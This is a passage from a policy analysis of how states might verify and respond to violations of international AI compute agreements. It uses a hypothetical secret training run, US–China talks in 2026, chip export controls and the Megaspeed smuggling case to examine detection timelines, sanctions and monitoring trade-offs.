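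| | Chips only verify | Chips enforce agreed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions to make in advance | What states must prove about their AI work | What the chips refuse to do, and who must sign changes |
| Decisions left for after a violation | Whether the evidence shows a violation, how to retaliate and for how long | How to respond if a state defeats the protection or makes unprotected chips |
| Main political risk | Nobody retaliates | States cannot agree on new rules, or one state escapes the old ones |

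Programmers would also struggle to turn some rules into code. Whether a computation is harmful often depends on what someone does with the result, which a chip cannot detect. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect any set of built-in rules to also need some ordinary verification.

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rival states to examine whether AI agreements would last. The first state to defect restarts a race to build advanced AI and improves its chance of winning, but both states lose the agreement's protection against catastrophe. In their example, winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power, and the first defector has a 75 percent chance of winning. They find that about a 10 percent risk of catastrophe could be enough to keep both states in the agreement.

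A rough version of the calculation shows why. Suppose the existing balance is worth 1, winning the race is worth 1.5, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. With a 75 percent chance of winning and no risk of catastrophe, defecting is worth 0.75 × 1.5, or 1.125, which is more than 1. An 11 percent risk of catastrophe lowers that to 0.89 × 1.125, or about 1, and at any higher risk defecting is worth less than keeping the balance.

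The example depends on the other state joining the race once it detects the defection. With these numbers it would, because racing is worth about 0.33 (0.89 × 0.25 × 1.5) and letting the defector win is worth nothing. Retaliation is therefore more credible than it was for Arden, which would have lost more than it gained by responding fully. But the result assumes that losing is as bad as a catastrophe. A government that feared extinction more than defeat might prefer one reckless project to two. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders could face this choice, weighing the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

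Aarne and Petrie conclude that agreements would probably be more stable if chips only verified compliance and did not enforce the rules, because a state could stop complying as soon as it detected another's violation. If chips enforced the rules, a state that had secretly learned to defeat the protection could race ahead while its rivals' chips remained locked. It could also refuse to unlock them if changes needed its signature. Enforcement by chips would be safer if a few hours of cheating could give a state a decisive advantage, but in April 2025 Aarne and Petrie did not find that particularly plausible.

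The proposals also discuss chips that stop working unless a government renews their licence. If a state hid some chips and claimed to have lost them, other states could make sure that the missing chips got no new licence. To prevent abuse, designers could let a chip run with a licence from any one of several major states. But then a violator's chips would stop working only if all of those states refused a licence, so any one of them could protect itself or an ally.

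## What would stand in the way of responding to an AI violation?

No AI agreement in force sets penalties for breaking it, so nobody has yet had to respond to a violation of one. The closest evidence comes from arms control and US limits on selling AI chips to China, but both are only analogies.

### Where US–China talks stood in late 2026

The United States and China have agreed to discuss AI, but they have not agreed to limit how powerful it can become. When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, he and President Trump set up a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and promised a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), calls AI "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. The White House did not say which incidents would require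 an alert or what each side would have to share. By mid-November the channel was still not operating, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the talks to prepare the channel left out chip export controls.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", which he did not specify (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that a human should always be involved in major military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work. Compliance would be hard to check, because satellites cannot show whether a person or a program approved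 a strike.

Trump's position has shifted. Just after the September summit he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November he said he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, has a more basic objection. A week before the September summit, he said that China had "already rejected" slowing down and that, unlike in the Cold War, "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Sacks is right that the technical methods for checking how a state uses its chips are immature, and Shih and colleagues also say that the mechanisms they discuss vary in maturity. But "can't verify" is too strong, because intelligence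 agencies could probably find a hidden site with 10,000 chips, and inspectors could count the chips at a declared one.

Chinese commentators also have doubts. Before the summit, an account linked to Chinese state media wrote that substantive talks could start only once the United States had shown that its safety rules worked on its own companies. At the end of September, six American companies signed a safety accord at the White House. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that it does not legally require them to change what they do.

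### A secret 100-day training run

Suppose Arden and Belmark, the neighbours in the earlier examples, both have large AI industries and agree to declare every training run above a certain size. Belmark secretly starts a run that will take 100 days. On day 40, Arden's analysts notice that a data centre is using far more electricity than its declared work requires.

The agreement has short deadlines. Belmark gets five days to explain itself and then one day to let inspectors in, as in MIRI's drafts. If neither step resolves the dispute, Arden can start a 30-day countdown, after which sanctions return unless the members vote to stop them, as in the Iran snapback.

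| Step | Deadline | Day reached if Arden complains at once | How long something similar took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belmark explains itself | 5 days | 45 | Six years before Moscow admitted that the Krasnoyarsk radar was illegal |
| Inspectors get in | 1 day | 46 | About 17 months so far at Iran's bombed nuclear sites |
| Sanctions return | 30 days | 76 | 30 days for the Iran snapback, after more than five years of hesitation |

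The 24 days that Arden has to spare on paper must cover every step that has no deadline. Arden's analysts must rule out an innocent reason for the electricity use, the treaty's council must approve the inspection, inspectors must write up what they find, and Arden's cabinet must decide to start the countdown. In the launcher example, steps like these took nine months. The United States took six years after the first flight of Russia's 9M729 missile to publish a finding. Even in the Krasnoyarsk case, where it acted unusually fast, it took about six months.

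The margin also depends on how many chips Belmark has. The three deadlines add up to 36 days, so with a 100-day run Arden must complain by day 64. With twice as many chips, Belmark could finish the same run in about 50 days, and Arden would have to complain by day 14.

Arden has other options, some of which need nobody else's consent.

| Response | Who has to agree | Earliest day | Could it stop the run? |
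|---|---|---|---|
| Private questions | Arden | 40 | Only if Belmark backs down |
| Inspection | The council, and in practice Belmark | 46 | No, but it could settle the facts |
| Withholding Arden's own declarations | Arden | 46 | No |
| Stopping chip sales to Belmark | Arden and the countries that supply chips and chip-making machines | 46, or months later if suppliers hesitate | No, Belmark already has the chips it is using |
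| Snapback sanctions | Arden, unless the members vote to stop them | 76 | Probably not in 24 days |
| A rival training run | Arden | Starts on day 46, ends on day 146 | No |
| Remote shutdown | Whoever controls the switch | 46 | Yes, if the hidden chips have a switch |
| Sabotage or air strikes | Arden's leaders | Within days, if plans exist | Perhaps, at the risk of war |

So almost none of the responses possible before day 100 would stop the run unless Belmark chose to give in. The exceptions are attacks and shutdown switches, though a cheat would try to keep the switches off its hidden chips.

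Stopping the run late might not achieve much either. By day 76, Belmark would have done about three quarters of the computation, and the model would probably be close to its final ability. Developers also save copies of a model during training so that they don't lose all their work if something breaks. Belmark could switch off the chips, wait for the sanctions to end and resume from the last copy. An effective settlement would therefore have to cover the copies, which would fit on a few hard drives.

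A response can deter Belmark even if it would come too late to stop the violation. If Belmark expected ten years of sanctions from day 76, it might never begin the violation. This works only if Belmark expects the sanctions to last, and if the finished model would not make them irrelevant.

### What if the lead lasts?

A finished missile gives its owner an advantage that others can usually offset eventually. The advantage from an AI model might be harder to offset, because a sufficiently capable model could help its owner build the next one faster.

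In June 2026 Sacks estimated the American lead over China at six to nine months, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. In September Trump estimated it at a year or more. If leads stay that short, Arden can catch up, and a penalty that lasts several years will outlast Belmark's gain. But if a lead can become permanent, no later penalty matters much, and the whole response has to come within 60 days of detection.

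The possibility of a permanent lead also changes how much evidence a government will want. In the launcher example, Arden should have accused Belmark once it was more than 25 percent sure. If a false accusation would do Arden 3 units of harm and ignoring a real training run would do 97, that threshold falls to 3 percent. Arden would then have reason to accuse Belmark even when Belmark was almost certainly innocent. If Arden responded with an air strike instead of an accusation, a mistake would do much more harm, and the threshold would rise again. But leaders who believed they were about to lose permanently might not weigh that harm carefully.

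In one respect, an AI violation is easier to respond to than violations involving many weapons, because a large training run produces evidence before the model is ready. The run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of power for weeks or months. A biological weapons programme may never be so visible.

### The same chips do everything

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which published the studies by Koch and colleagues and by Dodge, argued in a July paper that comparing AI to weapons is a mistake, because AI is a general-purpose capability and states compete over computing power, factories, talent and energy. Arms control's usual method of counting and capping weapons does not fit that kind of competition.

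The legal uses of AI hardware make it harder to respond to a violation than to monitor for one, because inspectors can count chips whatever the chips are used for. The United States could ask Moscow to demolish a radar because the radar had few other uses. But Belmark's data centre may run hospital software and a popular chatbot alongside the illegal training, so switching it off would hurt many people who had done nothing wrong. The legal work also gives Belmark an innocent explanation for almost anything Arden sees.

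Sanctions would also hurt companies in the responding country. Nvidia would lose a customer if chip sales were banned, and a fall in AI share prices would affect anyone with a pension fund. Trump's remark about trillions of dollars suggests how much this could matter to a president. But a few companies control the supply of chips, and they can act faster than governments. In the chip-smuggling case described below, Nvidia cut off a suspect buyer 17 months before the US government did.

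Much of that supply is in allied or friendly countries. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the chips' finest patterns, and Japanese companies supply much of the other equipment and many of the chemicals. If all three countries acted together, a violator without its own chip industry would struggle to replace or expand its stock of chips. This is much more leverage than Britain and France had over Germany in the 1920s.

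It would be slow, though. The United States restricted sales of advanced chip-making equipment to China in October 2022. Japan's matching rules took effect in July 2023, and the Dutch rules in September 2023. Both governments had to consider companies that sold a great deal to China, just as Corrin had to consider its sales to Belmark.

Taiwan would be in the most dangerous position. China claims the island, and PBS's *Trump and Xi hold meeting as China state visit begins* quotes the Communist Party's newspaper calling Taiwan "the first red line that cannot be crossed" in relations with Washington. If China were the suspected violator, Taiwan would risk a separate and more serious crisis by joining an embargo. Its government might reasonably ask for American military guarantees before joining.

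### What American chip controls show

The United States has limited China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022, and its conduct in 2025 and 2026 is the closest record of how a government enforces limits on AI computing. These limits are national rules that China never accepted, so a Chinese company that evades them breaks American law but not a treaty commitment by Beijing. Enforcement should be easier than under an international agreement, because Washington writes the rules, judges the evidence and chooses the penalty by itself, and no council or veto can block it.

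Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that reportedly bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips, is the best-documented case. The Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, began investigating it in 2024 on suspicion that it was diverting chips to China. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, agents visited the company with Singaporean authorities in June 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to it the same month, and the Justice Department took over a criminal investigation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

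Commerce could also have put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which bars American companies from selling sensitive technology to a listed buyer without a licence. It did not do so until 23 November 2026 (Revell 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). That was 17 months after the visit, long enough for five 100-day training runs. Bessent said that the Treasury and three other agencies had wanted the listing for months but that "Commerce has the pen" (Hindustan Times, *‘Commerce has the pen’*). By November, press reports of a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a Megaspeed executive had made the delay a public scandal.

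There may have been good reasons for some of the delay. Investigators often prefer not to alert a suspect, and Nvidia's own ban had already ended its direct sales to Megaspeed. But Bessent instead described an argument between departments, much like the ones that shaped American responses to Soviet violations.

The rules themselves changed direction repeatedly.

| Date | American decision | Effect on China's access |
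|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Drops a Biden-era rule on chip sales worldwide before it applies | Looser |
| July 2025 | Agrees to license the H20 | Looser |
| September 2025 | Extends Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones | Tighter |
| November 2025 | Suspends that extension for a year | Looser |
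| December 2025 | Agrees to let China buy the more powerful H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Keeps the extension suspended until 10 January 2027 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Restricts data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies | Tighter |

The Affiliates Rule, the ownership rule meant to stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries, was in force for about six weeks. The United States suspended it in exchange for China suspending restrictions on rare earths, minerals that factories need for motors, electronics and weapons (Mondaq, *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security then extended the suspension (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026), and China kept several of its own trade measures against the United States suspended for another two months. In Ma's *China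 extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026), Chinese experts urged Washington to stop using new restrictions as leverage.

The exchange may have been good for the United States, since a shortage of rare earths could have done more immediate harm than some purchases by subsidiaries. Letting China buy the H200 may also have mattered less than critics feared. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But a government thinking of breaking an AI agreement would notice that American restrictions were negotiable, and that it might be able to escape a penalty by bargaining with minerals or tariffs.

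Chinese companies could also rent chips they could not buy. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, partly to supply computing power to customers in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes an 18-month gap between the May 2025 decision to drop the Biden-era rule and the new limits on remote access. The limits took effect on 19 November 2026, and data centres already supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies got 90 days to obtain licences. A training run on its 40th day when the rule took effect could have finished a month before the grace period ended.

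The rule's legal basis is also open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security once advised companies that renting out computing power was not subject to its rules, and later supported a bill to expand its authority. The bureau now says that renting it to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. A company accused over a 2025 contract could answer that it had followed official advice. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which suggests that Commerce did not want it.

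This evidence all comes from one country, mostly under one administration that bargains over trade more openly than most. A treaty might make a government more consistent, because other states would expect it to respond. But these delays occurred even though the government didn't have to persuade allies or overcome a veto, and an agreement would add both obstacles.

### When better monitoring makes the argument worse

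Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, expects trouble even if monitoring improves. In his August 2026 War on the Rocks article, which opens with the 1963 dispute over inspections, he considers an agreement like the one between Arden and Belmark. Under it, the United States and China could train any models they liked but would have to declare large training runs and let each other monitor those runs.

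The data that exposes a secret run could also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable a country's computing is and how quickly it could mobilise chips in a crisis. Better analysis makes all of these easier to infer. Each government would therefore try to release less data, which would leave more doubt about whether it was complying. Opponents of the agreement would use that doubt to demand stricter proof, which would require more intrusive monitoring, revive the fear of spying and start the cycle again. Daley concludes that "a technically stronger monitor can therefore narrow the space for agreement".

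A government that detects an AI violation could also struggle to prove it without revealing how it found out. Suppose Arden found the secret run by combining electricity records with Belmark's monthly reports on its chips. If Arden publishes its reasoning, Belmark learns how much those reports reveal and can publicly call the monitoring espionage. If Arden keeps its reasoning secret, Corrin can say the evidence is weak.

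The history of arms control partly supports Daley. Soviet fear of spying helped prevent a complete nuclear test ban in 1963. But better measurements in 1988 eased the dispute over the size of Soviet tests, and the visit to Krasnoyarsk narrowed the argument about the radar there. In those two cases the hosts gave away little they valued. An AI data centre may contain a company's most valuable secrets, so Daley's cycle seems more likely there, though no rival states have yet tried monitoring each other's data centres.

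Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means that monitoring systems would separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state could check what inspectors had collected and kept. He admits that nobody knows whether this can work against a hostile government. He also wants a trusted panel to test claims about possible evasion, so that opponents can't present every imaginable trick as proof that an agreement is unverifiable. Joint technical trials could start before any treaty. The scientists who prepared the nuclear test ban's monitoring system spent two decades on such trials, which Daley thinks is far too long for AI.

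### Terms that might help

Daley also argues that states should agree in advance on graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or a suspension of market access. Arden and Belmark could write a timetable into their agreement. If Belmark had no convincing explanation by day 45, it would have to pause work at the suspected site. If it refused inspectors on day 46, Arden would close its market to Belmark's AI companies. If the site was still running on day 60, Arden would stop deliveries of chips and spare parts. Arden's ministers would not have to invent a response during a crisis, and would be more likely to impose a small penalty than a huge one.

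The timetable of penalties would also let a state decide in advance whether a violation was worth the penalty. Pakistan worked out how close to a bomb it could get without losing American aid, and Belmark could work out whether a finished model was worth losing access to a market. Imposing the small penalties first would also take days. An agreement could let the responding state skip to the heavier penalties when a training run was very large, but then the two sides would argue about the run's size.

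Negotiators could separate fact-finding from voting. The treaty's technical staff would have perhaps ten days to publish what they had seen, including the number of chips, the power the chips used and any refusal of access. Governments would vote only on how to respond. The IAEA's record is encouraging, because no member openly challenged its technical findings in the eight cases that reached its board before 2020. But governments that fear a report will try to control the people who write it. Russia ended the UN's Syria investigation by vetoing its renewal, and the United States emptied the WTO's appeals body by blocking appointments. In an agreement between two rivals, each would probably demand to choose half of the inspectors, and the two halves might write different reports.

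Countries could also authorise penalties in domestic law before anyone cheats. Arden's government would then already have the necessary powers on day 46, and would not have to stretch an old law, as the American rule on remote computing may do. The law could set a deadline for a decision without dictating the outcome. A bill from Senator Pete Ricketts would have given the Commerce Department 30 days to decide whether to list Megaspeed, according to Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026).

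Inspections need domestic laws too. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology quoted in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, says that Chinese regulators can examine the training data and algorithms behind public AI services, but that an independent evaluator has no legal right to follow a model through its training. In the United States, such access has only been proposed. If neither country changed its law, a company could turn inspectors away and its government might have no power to overrule it.

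But a legislature can withdraw penalties it has authorised. Congress exempted wheat from its sanctions on Pakistan within two months, and a president who can suspend the Affiliates Rule in exchange for rare earths could also suspend a penalty for illegal training. Such a law would reassure other countries less if China passed it, because the party leadership there stands above the courts.

The chip-supplying countries could promise to consult each other within, say, 48 hours of a serious complaint, and to hold back shipments to the suspect while they talked. Delay would then hurt the violator. They could build on an existing group. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan and South Korea, signed a declaration promising to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. VOA's list of signatories does not include Taiwan or the Netherlands.

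China would be unlikely to sign an AI agreement that gave Taiwan a formal role. The suppliers could make a separate arrangement among themselves, but Beijing already objects to what its foreign ministry calls closed and exclusive groupings, and might refuse to join an agreement that such a group could enforce against it. A pause in shipments also would not affect the chips already in Belmark's data centre, so it would matter more in a dispute that lasted for years.

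Finally, the limits could be low enough to leave time for a slow response, but lowering an already low limit on training runs gains little time. Suppose Belmark's model becomes dangerous only when the run is complete, on day 100. If the legal limit is a tenth of the run's total computation, the run exceeds it on day 10. Lowering the limit to a hundredth moves that to day 1, which gives Arden only nine more days.

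Limiting the number of chips that a state could plausibly hide helps much more. With a tenth as many chips, the run would take 1,000 days. If Arden detected the run at the same stage, on day 400, it would have 600 days to respond. That is enough time for the Megaspeed listing and almost enough for the shelters in the launcher example.

But a site with a tenth as many chips is also harder to find, so Arden might not detect it until much later. Strict limits would also bring many more companies and universities under inspection. If one check in 200 gives a false alarm, 6,000 checks a year would produce 30 of them, and ministers might stop taking alarms seriously. The extra time would also shrink as algorithms improved. If the necessary computation fell to a third each year, a run that took 1,000 days would take about 110 after two years. The two governments would have to keep lowering the limits,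 and each reduction would need the consent of a state that might be planning to cheat.
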